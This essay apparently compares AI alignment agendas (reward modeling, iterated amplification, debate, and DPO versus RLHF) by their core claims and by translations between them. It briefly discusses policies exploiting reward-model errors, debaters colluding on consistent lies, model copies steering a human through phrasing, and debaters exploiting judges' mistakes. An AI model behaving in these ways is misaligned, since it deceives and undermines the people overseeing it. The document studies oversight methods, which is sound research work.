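This is good evidence that there are two communities, but not that they have different ideas. The labels come from keywords, so the study shows that people who use the same vocabulary tend to write together. Roytburg and Miller observe that work on accountability in AI ethics and work on scalable oversight in AI safety both deal with reliable human supervision of complex systems. If two teams on opposite sides had the same idea, the network would still show them far apart.

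Citation networks record influence more directly by linking a paper to the works it cites, but they too can mislead. Bowman and colleagues' citation of the 2016 paper looks like continuity, but they give a new definition. A citation may also come from a critic of the cited work.

Bibliographic coupling links two papers by the references they share, even if neither cites the other. One common score is the number of shared references divided by the square root of the product of the two totals. It ranges from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. If a paper with 40 references and one with 90 have 12 in common, their score is 12 / √(40 × 90) = 12 / 60 = 0.20. Even if the longer list contained all of the shorter one, these two papers would score only 40 / 60, or about 0.67, because their lists differ in length.

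A score of 0.20 means little on its own. The 12 shared references might contain the specific argument both papers rely on, or they might be standard works on RLHF that everyone in the field cites. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) used coupling to identify 155 research areas across 12 fields, including offshore wind power and pancreatic cancer treatment. Those two are much easier to tell apart than debate and amplification, whose supporters read the same papers.

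Publication records also omit much of the alignment literature. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints, partly because they had not been peer reviewed. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) warned in *AI safety*, an earlier survey based on keyword searches, that many interesting ideas in the field appear only in preprints, blog posts and their comments, which makes reinvention more likely. Leike and Christiano compared their proposals in such comments in 2018, so a map of conference papers would miss some of the best evidence about how the proposals are related.

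### Maps based on wording

Text clustering groups papers by content. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Software then groups the texts whose lists are closest. Kirchner and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to alignment papers and forum posts in 2022. The 2025 index also tried automated clustering, but its compilers judged the results poor and kept their own categories.

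Psychologists have adapted embeddings to look for naming errors. *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement* compares the names of psychological scales with the questions they contain. Scales with similar names but dissimilar questions suggest a jingle fallacy, and scales with dissimilar names but similar questions suggest a jangle fallacy. The number of suspected errors depends on the similarity threshold researchers choose, but the ratio of jingle to jangle errors stays about the same.

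A reviewer could do the same with alignment agendas by comparing each name with the definitions and training procedures published under it. The results would need follow-up because, as Hartman cautions, these methods find patterns in how people use language, which can suggest but not establish that two concepts are the same. *What are we really measuring?* adds that questions about the same psychological process may fall into separate groups because they use different vocabularies. Similarly, two descriptions of one training procedure could be grouped separately if one used terms from game theory and the other used terms from work on human feedback.

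### Why maps do not reveal hard cores

Shared authors, references and vocabulary do not show which claims researchers keep after an unfavorable result. Christiano, for example, worked on RLHF and amplification, and later helped design a version of debate with cross-examination. A co-authorship network would place all three close together because of him, whether or not they depend on the same assumptions.

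Maps can also exaggerate overlap when programmes share tools. Wortha and colleagues faced this problem in research on self-regulation, or how learners manage their thinking, emotions and behavior. They used Lakatos's criterion to sort the field into four traditions. One explains self-regulation by how learners monitor and control their learning, and another by basic capacities such as working memory. Both refer to mental effort, so a search for that term would find papers from each, but their explanations of what fundamentally makes self-regulation possible differ.

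Wortha and 13 colleagues, including representatives of all four traditions, identified these cores by writing out the central assumptions of each tradition, not by clustering papers. Alignment researchers could do the same for any two agendas that a map places close together, starting with the people who would object to describing the two as one.

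## Step two: write down the claims each agenda cannot give up

Reward modeling, amplification and debate each have a 2018 paper that describes a procedure, gives reasons to expect it to work, and discusses many variations. The variations help identify each agenda's hard core, because authors who describe a variation under the same name evidently regard the changed part as optional.

To apply the removal test, you list the steps of the agenda's procedure and the assumptions behind it, then remove one item at a time and ask whether its authors would still call the result by the same name and expect it to work. An item belongs to the protective belt if they would, and to the core if they say the proposal depends on it or treat the version without it as a different proposal. The result is a first draft of the core, which may need revising in light of the agenda's later failures.

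It also helps to apply every procedure to the same question. Leike and colleagues ask how many pineapples there are in Denmark, and suggest working it out from the population, how many pineapples the average Dane eats in a year, and how long pineapples stay in storage. If 6 million Danes each eat two pineapples a year, they eat 12 million in total. If pineapples stay in storage for two weeks, there are 12 million × 2/52, or about 460,000, in the country.

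### Reward modeling

Leike and colleagues train the reward model and the policy at the same time, so the user keeps giving feedback as the policy learns and can notice and correct exploits. In earlier experiments on Atari games, when researchers trained a new policy against a finished, frozen reward model, the policy's predicted score kept rising while its real score collapsed.

The paper states two assumptions. Assumption 1 is that a model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough. Assumption 2 is that, for many tasks people care about, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior.

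Leike and colleagues admit that Assumption 2 fails for some tasks, such as yes-or-no questions, where there is hardly any outcome to examine. The pineapple question has the same problem if the policy outputs only a number, because the user would have to make the estimate themselves to choose between 460,000 and 12 million. Leike and colleagues propose asking for an explanation as well, since checking an explanation is usually easier than producing one. With an explanation, the user can see that the 12 million estimate leaves out storage time.

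The proposal fails without Assumption 1, even though a suitable reward always exists in principle. A history is a full record of what the policy does and observes. If the policy behaves as it should in at least one possible history, a reward given only for such histories will make the highest-scoring policy a well-behaved one. But a reward model may not be able to learn this reward from a practical amount of feedback, or stay accurate in situations the policy has never visited. Leike and colleagues call the policy's ability to exploit errors in the reward "possibly the greatest weakness" of their approach.

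Removing Assumption 2 does less damage, because a user who can do a task but finds the results hard to judge can demonstrate it instead, and the agenda allows demonstrations as feedback. But it would lose the prospect of training a policy to do things its user cannot do. The goal is a method that still works for systems with superhuman abilities, so Assumption 2 is essential to the agenda even though the technique can work without it.

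The paper's section on alternatives to reward modeling is an unreliable guide to what falls outside the core. It lists inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations, but also says this can be viewed as an approach to reward modeling. The reasons given against the alternatives are more informative. For instance, one objection to training a policy only to please the user at each moment is that the user then has to work out which actions will lead to good results later. Reward modeling leaves that to the policy. The core therefore includes this division of labor, in which the user conveys what to achieve and the policy finds out how. The form of feedback, the type of neural network and the training algorithm are all replaceable.

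Recursive reward modeling starts with tasks that are easy to judge and repeats the procedure on harder ones, using each trained policy to help the user judge the next. In one of the paper's examples, the user wants a policy that writes fantasy novels but doesn't have time to read every draft. Assistants, also trained through reward modeling, summarize the plot, check the grammar and assess the characters and prose to help the user score the novel.

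For the pineapple question, one assistant could check the population figure, another the sales figures and another how long pineapples keep. The user would then compare two worked estimates. If nobody checks the storage time, the user will not catch a policy that justifies an answer of 12 million by claiming pineapples keep for a year. Leike and colleagues make the general point that the checks have to cover every aspect of the outcome, because the policy may do anything with an aspect that nobody assesses.

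Recursion makes Assumption 2 indispensable, since each assistant's job has to be simpler than the task it helps to judge. The argument that recursion is safe also requires that errors stay in check from round to round. An assistant's mistakes lead the user to reward some wrong answers, and the policy that learns from those rewards becomes the next assistant. Leike and colleagues describe whether errors accumulate as an open question. They say that if something keeps errors in check, one can argue by induction, from each policy to the next, that every policy in the series is aligned. Without that condition, people could still run the procedure and use the name, but they would lose this argument for its safety, so the condition belongs in the core even though the paper leaves it open.

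### Amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) starts with a human expert who has several copies of a model to help. The human divides a question into subquestions, a copy of the model answers each one, and the human combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly from the original question. Its answers are random at first, so the human can answer only what they already know, and the model learns to copy those simple answers. The human can then use the model to answer slightly harder questions, which it learns to answer too.

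A person could not do this for every training example, so four processes run in parallel:

1. The human works through a sample of questions, and software records every subquestion and final answer.
2. A separate model learns to predict the human's decisions.
3. This predictor takes the human's place on many more questions, while the main model continues to answer the subquestions.
4. The main model trains on the resulting pairs of questions and answers.

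For the pineapple question, the human would ask three copies for the population, the yearly consumption and the storage time, then combine their answers to get 460,000. The model would learn to produce that number directly from the question, perhaps by a different method. In a later round, someone estimating how much fruit there is in Scandinavia could use the pineapple answer as part of the estimate.

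Christiano and colleagues' "key assumption" is that a human can coordinate several copies of the model to do better than one copy. The team can be very inefficient, since the model still has something to learn from if ten copies together do 10% better than one alone. According to *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), OpenAI's announcement of the paper, a person given a piece of a task must be able to identify its smaller parts and do the very smallest ones unaided. For example, someone defending a computer network might not be able to plan the whole defense, but could separate attacks on servers from attacks on routers and say whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

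If the key assumption is false, the team's answers are no better than the model's own and training on them achieves nothing, so the assumption is part of the core. It is still in doubt. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), nobody has settled which tasks people can usefully break up, and the pieces may lose context that matters to the whole.

It is less clear whether decomposition itself is essential. Christiano and colleagues list delegating subquestions as one of three design decisions, which implies that a human could coordinate the copies in some other way. However, they conclude with hope only "as long as humans are able to decompose a task into simpler pieces". In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano invited arguments against his approach and listed obstacles that might "totally kill" it, including the possibility that people cannot safely decompose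 some important kinds of thinking. Decomposition is therefore probably more central to the approach than the phrase "design decision" suggests.

The human's role is also ambiguous. Christiano and colleagues write that the human must be involved because nothing else defines a good answer. For example, comparing two designs for a transit system requires deciding how much cost matters relative to who gets a bus route, and the human makes that value judgment when combining the answers. Yet in their experiments a hand-written program, not a human, decomposed five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. They still called the method Iterated Amplification. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers, but they warned that the results don't show whether people can decompose real tasks.

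The procedure therefore needs something that divides questions and combines answers in a way that expresses the goal. A human can do this, and so can a program if someone has already written the goal into it. This fits Christiano's remark in the 2018 forum discussion that the human is not essential. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) describes the amplification step as an agent decomposing a task, without mentioning a human or explaining where the goal comes from.

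The training step shows that a shared name can hide a change in the core. Christiano and colleagues trained their model to imitate the team's answers, but said that future versions might use the team to define a reward and train the model to maximize it. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, calls both kinds amplification, though he cautions that his versions are not official ones. He explains that perfect imitation, repeated indefinitely, would behave like an enormous tree of people consulting one another. If the model instead maximizes the human's approval, the tree also contains models trained to please people, which may give answers that only sound good. Both versions therefore need people who reason well together, but the approval version also needs people who are hard to fool. Because the choice of training method changes the argument for safety,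 a reviewer should write down two cores, even though the shared name suggests that the choice belongs to the belt.

Amplification has to assume that errors stay small. Christiano and colleagues do not list this assumption, but their data show why it is needed. The model was always less accurate than the team it imitated. The team was slightly less accurate on questions at one level of difficulty than the model was at the level below, because the team needed several correct answers from that level. If a question needs three subanswers and each is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all three will be right about 86% of the time. If each subanswer instead depends on three answers of its own, with the same 95% accuracy, all nine will be right only about 63% of the time. The experiments had some protection against such errors, because the program returned a question mark when the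 subanswers were inconsistent.

The survey *AI Alignment* lists as a "crucial assumption" of amplification that errors do not keep accumulating. It cites Leike and colleagues, who raised this as an open question about recursive reward modeling rather than as an assumption of amplification. The assumption still belongs among the claims amplification cannot give up, because Christiano's own list of potentially fatal obstacles includes errors that amplification makes worse.

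The founding paper also leaves out a claim about motives. Its argument that teams of copies outperform single copies is about competence, and it assumes the copies will cooperate because each one trains only to solve the problem it receives. The critique *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* identifies a further assumption, that a team of well-behaved copies will itself be well behaved. Its author doubts this because the copies can lead a human who relies on their summaries and predictions to almost any decision by how they phrase them. If the assumption is false, the procedure could produce a very capable model that nobody has reason to trust. Since amplification is meant as a safety method, the assumption has to be listed among its core claims.

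Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, objected in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* that he saw "a lot of free variables" in what Christiano might mean. He thought Christiano's replies would answer one of his objections but make other difficulties worse, and he could not find one consistent version in which everything worked. Whether or not he was right, his objection is a good reason to specify one version of amplification before comparing it with anything else.

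### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a zero-sum game in which two AI debaters compete to convince a human judge. Both see a question and state an answer, which may be the same one. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit, and the judge decides who won, for example by asking which debater said the most useful true thing. A single model can learn both roles by playing against itself, as programs do for chess and Go. After training, the model can give its opening answer without a debate.

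Suppose that, early in training, one debater, Alice, says there are 460,000 pineapples in Denmark and another, Bob, says 12 million. Alice objects that Bob has counted a whole year's pineapples as if they were all in the country at once. Bob replies that pineapples keep for a year. Alice quotes a storage guide that says two weeks. The dispute has narrowed to how long pineapples keep, so the judge no longer has to make the estimate or check the population. But the debaters must not be able to invent the evidence they reveal. The paper gives the example of a coin toss, where there is no use debating the result if nobody ever shows the coin.

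The central claim is that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper's clearest illustration is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says how many primes are below about a million, and how many are in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half and Bob picks again. After 20 rounds only one number is left, and the judge only has to test whether it is prime.

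Irving and colleagues generalize this with a theorem. With perfect debaters and a judge limited to quick calculations, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. A judge who sees only one answer and its supporting evidence can settle problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe NP is much smaller than PSPACE. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, since real judges make mistakes and real debaters are imperfect.

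The central claim fails the removal test because "AI Safety via Debate" says that debate's usefulness for alignment rests on it. The exact wording matters because Leike and colleagues' paraphrase, that telling the truth is easier than lying, leaves out a requirement. Under the original claim, Alice must be able to show the judge what is wrong with a complicated false estimate. She could find it easy to state the correct number of pineapples and still be unable to do that.

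Debate also cannot give up competition between the debaters. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but there is no independent measure of honesty, so the debaters could agree on a consistent set of lies and both collect the reward.

An easily overlooked rule for the judge is just as important: a debater needs to expose only one flaw in the opponent's case to win. According to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges in the original proposal automatically vote against anyone caught in a lie, so the best debaters should never lie if lies are easier to refute than the truth. Without the rule, Bob could make nine good points and one false one and still win on balance. Alice would have to answer all ten, and debates could no longer be short. Irving and colleagues admit that judges may find the rule unnatural, since a judge persuaded by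 Bob's other points will be tempted to side with him anyway.

Much of the rest of the debate proposal is replaceable. "AI safety via debate" suggests letting debaters speak simultaneously, using a new pair of debaters at every step, giving graded scores, and training a model to predict the judge's decisions. Hubinger still uses the name "debate" for a version in which a debater can cross-examine earlier copies of its opponent.

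Making debaters commit to an answer in advance is a borderline case of a claim that debate cannot give up. In an experiment in "AI safety via debate", the founding paper, two programs argued about a handwritten digit by revealing six pixels to a judge that could not see the rest. The honest program won 88.9% of the time when its opponent had to name a false answer beforehand, and 74.4% of the time when it didn't have to. The paper treats both versions as debate but describes the version with commitment as closer to what was intended.

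The paper is vaguer about how good the judge has to be. Irving and colleagues argue that above some level of judging ability, only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can do, but they do not know whether people reach that level. (*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* credits a similar idea to a 2019 paper by Irving and Amanda Askell, but the idea had already appeared in 2018.) One worry is that people tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. The suggested remedies, such as a majority vote or training the judges, belong to the belt, but the claim that some available judge is good enough belongs to the core.

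It is also unclear which questions the central claim covers. If Bob answers 500,000 instead of 12 million, neither debater may be able to refute the other, because every figure in the estimate is uncertain. The authors suggest making debaters state their confidence, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only when a debater overstates their confidence in it. Alice might then say that the number is probably between 200,000 and a million. But the authors want experiments before anyone relies on such debates.

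The largest gap is how skilled the debaters must be. Irving and colleagues expect perfect players to be honest. They hope nearly perfect players will be too, but call this "far from a solid argument". No experiment on real models can count against the central claim if it applies only to perfect debaters, but one bad result could refute it if it applies to any pair of models. To be usable, the core claim has to specify how skilled the debaters are, who is judging and what kind of question they are debating.

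### The cores side by side

The table gives the version of each agenda from its founding paper and includes the conditions about errors and motives that amplification needs. For amplification, the last column refers to the human who coordinates the copies, because that person's decisions supply the training signal.

| Agenda | Core claims | Replaceable | Help required from the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
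| Reward modeling | A reward model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough to train a policy on. For tasks beyond the user's own ability, judging is easier than doing. | Form of feedback, type of network, training algorithm | Judge outcomes without assistance |
| Recursive reward modeling | As above, and people can divide the judging into simpler jobs for earlier policies, whose errors do not accumulate. | Kind of assistance, separate or shared models | Choose checks that cover every aspect of the outcome, and combine the results |
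| Amplification | Coordinated copies of a model do better than one copy. Over many rounds, errors stay small and the copies keep working toward the human's goal. | The human, if something else supplies the goal; possibly the way the copies work together. Replacing imitation with approval keeps the name but changes the core. | Divide questions, answer the smallest ones, and make value judgments when combining answers |
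| Debate | Between competing debaters of similar skill, before a good enough judge, lying is harder than refuting a lie. One exposed lie loses the debate. | Order of turns, number of debaters, scoring scale, use of a model to predict verdicts | Follow one line of argument, settle the last disputed point, and rule against a proven lie however persuasive the rest is |

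## Step three: try to restate one agenda as another

After writing down the core claims of two agendas, a reviewer can try to restate one in the terms of the other. If nothing important changes, the two names probably refer to one idea. If the reviewer has to drop or add a claim to make the restatement work, that claim may well be the real difference between the agendas.

### What a translation has to preserve

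Philosophers of science who study theoretical equivalence ask when two theories are the same theory in different words. They commonly require a translation in each direction, and translating a claim into the other theory and back must give a claim equivalent to the original. A translation in only one direction shows that one theory contains a version of the other, but the larger theory may include much more.

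For example, Irving and colleagues describe a variant of debate in which a new pair of debaters takes over at every step and the judge scores each pair separately. This variant can reproduce ordinary two-player debate if the judge gives every debater on Alice's side the same score, but the researchers knew of no natural way to reproduce the general variant with only two players. So if ordinary debate works, the variant also works when scored that way. If the variant fails under some other scoring rule, ordinary debate may still be sound.

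Alignment proposals are procedures, so comparing them also means deciding when two algorithms are the same. Computer scientists have no single accepted rule for this. Correct sorting programs, for example, all return the same list, but they can use very different methods. To sort 10,000 items, a program that compares each new item with the already sorted ones, one by one, may need about 50 million comparisons. A program that repeatedly merges shorter sorted lists needs fewer than 130,000. That difference matters to someone who pays for the computer time, but not to someone who only wants the sorted list.

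A restatement of an alignment proposal has to preserve the conditions under which the proposal's claim holds, because they are part of its core. If one version needs people to recognize a good answer and the other needs them to produce one, they are different proposals, even if both would result in the same model given perfect people and ideal training.

### An exact translation of reward modeling

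Ordinary RLHF trains a reward model first and a policy second. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed how to train the policy directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model.

The derivation starts from the same goal as RLHF. For a prompt x and an answer y, let π(y|x) be the probability that the policy gives that answer, and let π_ref(y|x) be the probability that the reference model gives it. The goal is to maximize the average, over the policy's own answers, of

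r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)).

The first term is the reward. The second is the penalty for drifting from the reference model, and β sets how strong it is. The policy that maximizes this average is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The best policy starts with the reference model's probabilities and increases them more for answers with higher rewards. Z(x) is the sum of the increased values over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. This policy is optimal because, for any policy, the average above equals β log Z(x) minus β times a measure of how far that policy is from this one. Z(x) doesn't depend on the policy, so the average is highest when the distance is zero.

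Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Nobody can calculate Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so the Z(x) term is the same for both and cancels.

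Suppose β is 0.1 and the log ratios for A and B are 2 and −1. The policy is then about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to give answer A, and about 0.37 times as likely to give answer B. Multiplying the log ratios by β gives 0.2 and −0.1. Adding β log Z(x) gives the full rewards, which are 0.7 and 0.4 if that term is 0.5, or 50.2 and 49.9 if it is 50. The rewards differ by 0.3 in both cases, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−0.3), or about 0.574.

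DPO adjusts the policy to match these predictions to people's actual choices as closely as possible. Each comparison makes the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely, and the adjustment is larger when the prediction was further off. In the example, the adjustment has a weight of 0.574 if the person chose B, and 0.426 if the person chose A as predicted. Rafailov and colleagues found that leaving out this weighting could make the language model degenerate.

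The translation works in both directions. Every policy defines a reward through its log ratios, and every reward defines a best policy. Converting a reward to a policy and back may change the reward, but only by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues count two such rewards as equivalent because they predict the same human preferences and lead to the same best policy. A good translation similarly specifies which differences it ignores and why they don't matter.

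DPO also keeps reward modeling's central claim, that a model can learn what people want from their judgments accurately enough to train a policy. It stores what it learns in the policy instead of in a separate reward model. If people's comparisons were a poor guide to what they want, both methods would fail. By the shared-core criterion, DPO is a variant of reward modeling despite its different name.

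### Why the two methods still behave differently

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that RLHF and DPO return the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of reward functions, training finds the exact optimum, and the policy can represent that optimum. The result then holds for any amount of preference data. Training a reward model first cannot add information that the comparisons lack, and it may lose some.

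Yet the two-stage method usually does better in practice, so at least one of the conditions must fail. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out what happens when the models are too limited to represent what they are supposed to learn. They assume unlimited data:

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
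| **Policy can express the best behavior** | Both methods do equally well | DPO does at least as well, sometimes better |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF does at least as well, sometimes better | Either may do better |

They tested these predictions on a small language model with 774 million parameters. RLHF did better than DPO when they froze half of the model's layers to limit the policy and supplied a perfect reward model. It did worse when they trained the whole policy but used a weak reward model.

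DPO has a further disadvantage when data is limited. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so each token's probability has to reflect how good all the possible continuations would be. A reward model only has to score the finished answer. If people's preferences depend on only a few features of an answer, a reward model needs to learn only those, but the best policy may depend on nearly all the features.

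Shi and colleagues built a task with two-token answers in which this makes a large difference. If k of d features matter and there are n comparisons, the reward model's error shrinks in proportion to k log d / n, while DPO's shrinks no faster than d / n. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, these are about 345 / n and 1,000 / n, ignoring constant factors. The proof covers only this task, but in experiments with between 1,000 and 9,000 real comparisons, a separate reward model also degraded less than DPO as the amount of data fell.

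Swamy and colleagues offer a related explanation that applies when judging an answer is easier than producing one. A fairly simple reward model may then be good enough, and it is easier to learn than a good policy. The reinforcement learning stage then only has to search among policies that are best for some simple reward. They also considered several other explanations, such as RLHF keeping the policy closer to the reference model, and found more evidence against those.

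The two methods also learn different things from the same comparisons. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary and DPO-style reward models from the same language models on the same data. In one experiment, the preferred answers agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed with it. Both kinds of reward model learned to rank the original answers perfectly. The ordinary reward models also ranked paraphrased answers perfectly, but the DPO-style ones were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so training had taught them to prefer the wrong paraphrases.

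Razin and colleagues attribute this to how each reward changes during training. An ordinary reward model computes its score from the language model's internal representation of the answer, which tends to be similar for answers with similar meanings. A DPO-style reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens, and raising the probability of one way of agreeing can lower that of another. In larger experiments, the DPO-style models were again worse with paraphrased or translated answers, but they did as well or better on unfamiliar subjects, so neither kind is more reliable in general.

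The same paper rejects the simpler explanation that a DPO-style model judges badly because it also has to learn to produce good answers. In another experiment, models had to recognize a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start, which is easy to check but hard to find. The DPO-style models identified the valid route in 99.3% of new cases, slightly more than the ordinary ones, but produced no valid routes themselves. This result does not refute Swamy and colleagues' explanation, which concerns how easily each model learns from limited data.

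A reviewer counting ideas should therefore count RLHF and DPO as one, but a developer still has to choose between them. Evidence about one method also applies only partly to the other. A study of whether people's choices between pairs of answers reflect what they want applies to both, but a study of how a reward model handles paraphrases may apply to only one. These differences remain even though this is the best case for translation, with a proof in both directions.

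### Debate restated as amplification

The translation between debate and amplification is much looser. Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better, and their paper has a section on the "approximate equivalence" of the two. They divide amplification into three modules and match each with a participant in a debate.

| Amplification | Debate | What still differs |
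|---|---|---|
| Answerer, which answers questions | One debater | The Answerer learns to reproduce the combined answers. The debater learns to win. |
| Questioner, which breaks a question into subquestions | The other debater | The Questioner learns from subquestions that people wrote. The debater learns by playing against its opponent. |
| Checker, which combines the answers to the subquestions | Judge | The Checker produces an answer. The judge chooses a winner. |

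Suppose the Answerer claims that there are 12 million pineapples in Denmark. A Questioner trained on human examples will ask what people usually ask, which may be the size of the population. A debater trained to win will immediately challenge the assumption about how long pineapples keep, because that assumption is wrong.

Irving and colleagues suggest two changes that would bring debate and amplification closer together. Developers could train the Questioner to help the Checker find inconsistencies in the Answerer's answers, which would turn amplification into a contest. They could also train debaters partly on statements written by people, which would make debate more like amplification. Other differences would remain. For example, debaters receive feedback on the whole game, while amplification gives feedback on each step. Irving and colleagues think developers could adjust these too,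 but they still call the equivalence "far from exact".

Almost any two training procedures can be made alike by changing enough of their parts, so the test is whether the changes affect the core claims. The change to the Questioner does. According to Irving and colleagues, debate assumes that lying is harder than arguing against a lie before a human judge, while ordinary amplification assumes that lying is harder than questioning a lie when both the judge and the questioner are human. The second assumption requires more of people. If human questions are enough to expose a lie, a debater at least as skilled as the questioner could expose it too. But if exposing the lie takes a question that no person would think of, debate might succeed where ordinary amplification fails.

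The restatement also adds an adversary that the original version of amplification lacks. A model that only imitates the combined answers isn't rewarded for misleading anyone, but debaters are rewarded for persuading the judge, so the judge's weaknesses matter more.

Debate and amplification can need different numbers of steps to answer the same question, such as which holiday destination is best. Suppose there are 1,024 possible destinations, and the human can only compare two at a time. In a debate, Alice names a destination and Bob wins if he can name a better one, so two statements are enough. Amplification has to run something like a knockout tournament. Each round halves the number of destinations, so it takes ten rounds to get from 1,024 to one, and the tree of questions has ten levels. Irving and colleagues present this as an apparent advantage of debate, but note that amplification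 gains it too if the Questioner trains as an adversary.

The advantage depends on the judge being right every time. Suppose instead that the judge has a 1% chance of getting each comparison wrong, independently of the others. In the tournament, the best destination has to win ten comparisons, and its chance of winning them all is 0.99^10, or about 90%. In the two-statement debate, Bob can search all 1,023 rivals for one that the judge would wrongly prefer. On average there will be about ten, so Bob will almost certainly find one if he can predict the judge's mistakes.

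A longer debate might fix this by letting Alice explain what is wrong with Bob's choice. In an example from Irving and colleagues, Bob's suggestion of Bali sounds better than Alaska until Alice points out that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time. But training the Questioner as an adversary, which makes the two methods equally fast, would also expose amplification to the same kind of search for the human's mistakes. Ordinary amplification has this weakness to a much lesser degree.

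This weakens Christiano and Irving's 2018 suggestion that debate and amplification would always succeed or fail together. The suggestion is most plausible for the modified versions, or when judges make no mistakes. A reviewer who wants to rely on it should first check which versions the researchers are training.

### Four proposals in one notation

Hubinger's overview makes it easier to compare more than two proposals at once by assessing 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI on the same four questions. Two concern safety: whether the training goal is good, and whether the trained model will pursue it. The other two concern competitiveness: whether developers can afford the training, and whether the resulting system can do what people want from advanced AI.

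The 11 proposals contain far fewer than 11 ideas. Seven of them combine debate, recursive reward modeling or some form of amplification with a safeguard against a model that learns the wrong goal. The safeguard can be tools for inspecting the model's internal workings, or extra training that penalizes whatever an overseer considers potentially catastrophic. Two more proposals add inspection tools to ordinary reinforcement learning or to reward modeling for a narrow task. The remaining two don't fit this pattern. One would use a model to extract knowledge from data without letting the model act, and the other would train a model only on science, engineering and mathematics.

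Someone could easily lengthen the list by recombining the same parts, for example by giving recursive reward modeling a safeguard that Hubinger pairs only with amplification. A reviewer should therefore compare proposals part by part. If two proposals share a training method, evidence against that method counts against both, whatever safeguards they add.

Hubinger describes the training methods with an operation he calls Amp(M), in which a person answers a question with access to a model M. Another alignment researcher used it to write four methods as variations on one procedure, in which Amp(M) provides the signal for training the next version of the model:

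- In imitative amplification, the model learns to imitate Amp(M).
- In approval-based amplification, it learns to earn the approval of Amp(M).
- In recursive reward modeling, it learns to score well on a reward function that Amp(M) specifies.
- In debate, it learns to win debates against Amp(M).

A commenter objected to the description of debate. In the original proposal, the model debates a copy of itself and the judge reads the debate without assistance, so the commenter suggested that the model learns to win against itself, as judged by a human. The researcher replied that one can treat the judge and one debater together as Amp(M). The model gives an answer, the judge and the other debater look for flaws in it, and the model gets a reward if they find none. The commenter accepted this as a reasonable way to think about debate.

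The reply works as a description, but it leaves out a difference in the human's role. In amplification, the person decides what to ask the model and how to use its answers. A debate judge doesn't direct either debater, and the debater who is supposed to be assisting is trying to win. Writing both methods as Amp(M) helps show what they have in common, but it doesn't show that they need the same things from people.

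The researcher also distinguished among the four, proposing six scales on which such proposals vary. They measure how much a proposal relies on high-quality human supervision, a specific structure, competition between AI systems, natural language, the ability to interpret a model's internal workings, and the choice of training environment. Imitative amplification demands the most from the supervisor, who has to find a good action at every step, while approval-based amplification only requires the supervisor to recognize one. Debate depends far more on competition than the other three do.

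Recursive reward modeling shows why the direction of a translation matters. Hubinger redraws it as a form of amplification and says his diagram describes the same process as the original paper's, as long as all the assistants are the same model at different stages of training. Leike and colleagues also allow entirely separate models as assistants, so his diagram covers only one version of their proposal.

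A translation also exists in the other direction. Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) shows that recursive reward modeling and approval-based amplification can both reproduce imitative amplification. A person works out an answer with the model's help, then scores the model's answer by how close it is to their own. The model scores highest by giving exactly the person's answer, which is what imitation would have taught it.

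The main reason for using recursive reward modeling is that judging a result is easier than producing it. This construction loses that advantage, because people have to produce their own answer before they can score others by their distance from it. The translation shows that someone could run recursive reward modeling as if it were imitative amplification, but not that the usual version depends on the same claims. If people were much better at recognizing good answers than at producing them, only the usual version would benefit.

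### What a shared complexity class shows

Irving and colleagues also use complexity classes, which group problems by the resources needed to solve them, to argue that debate and amplification are closely related. They assign debate to the class PSPACE, which can be defined through either games or recursion, in which a procedure calls itself on smaller parts of a problem. In both definitions, the number of moves or levels of recursion can grow only moderately with the size of the problem. Debate resembles the game and amplification resembles the recursion, so Irving and colleagues expect the two methods to have similar capabilities, at least in theory.

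Like the theorem about debate, this kind of analysis assumes perfect models and a human limited to quick calculations. A method reaches a class of problems if, for each one, the human has some strategy that makes an optimally trained model give the right answer. The human doesn't have to be able to check that answer alone.

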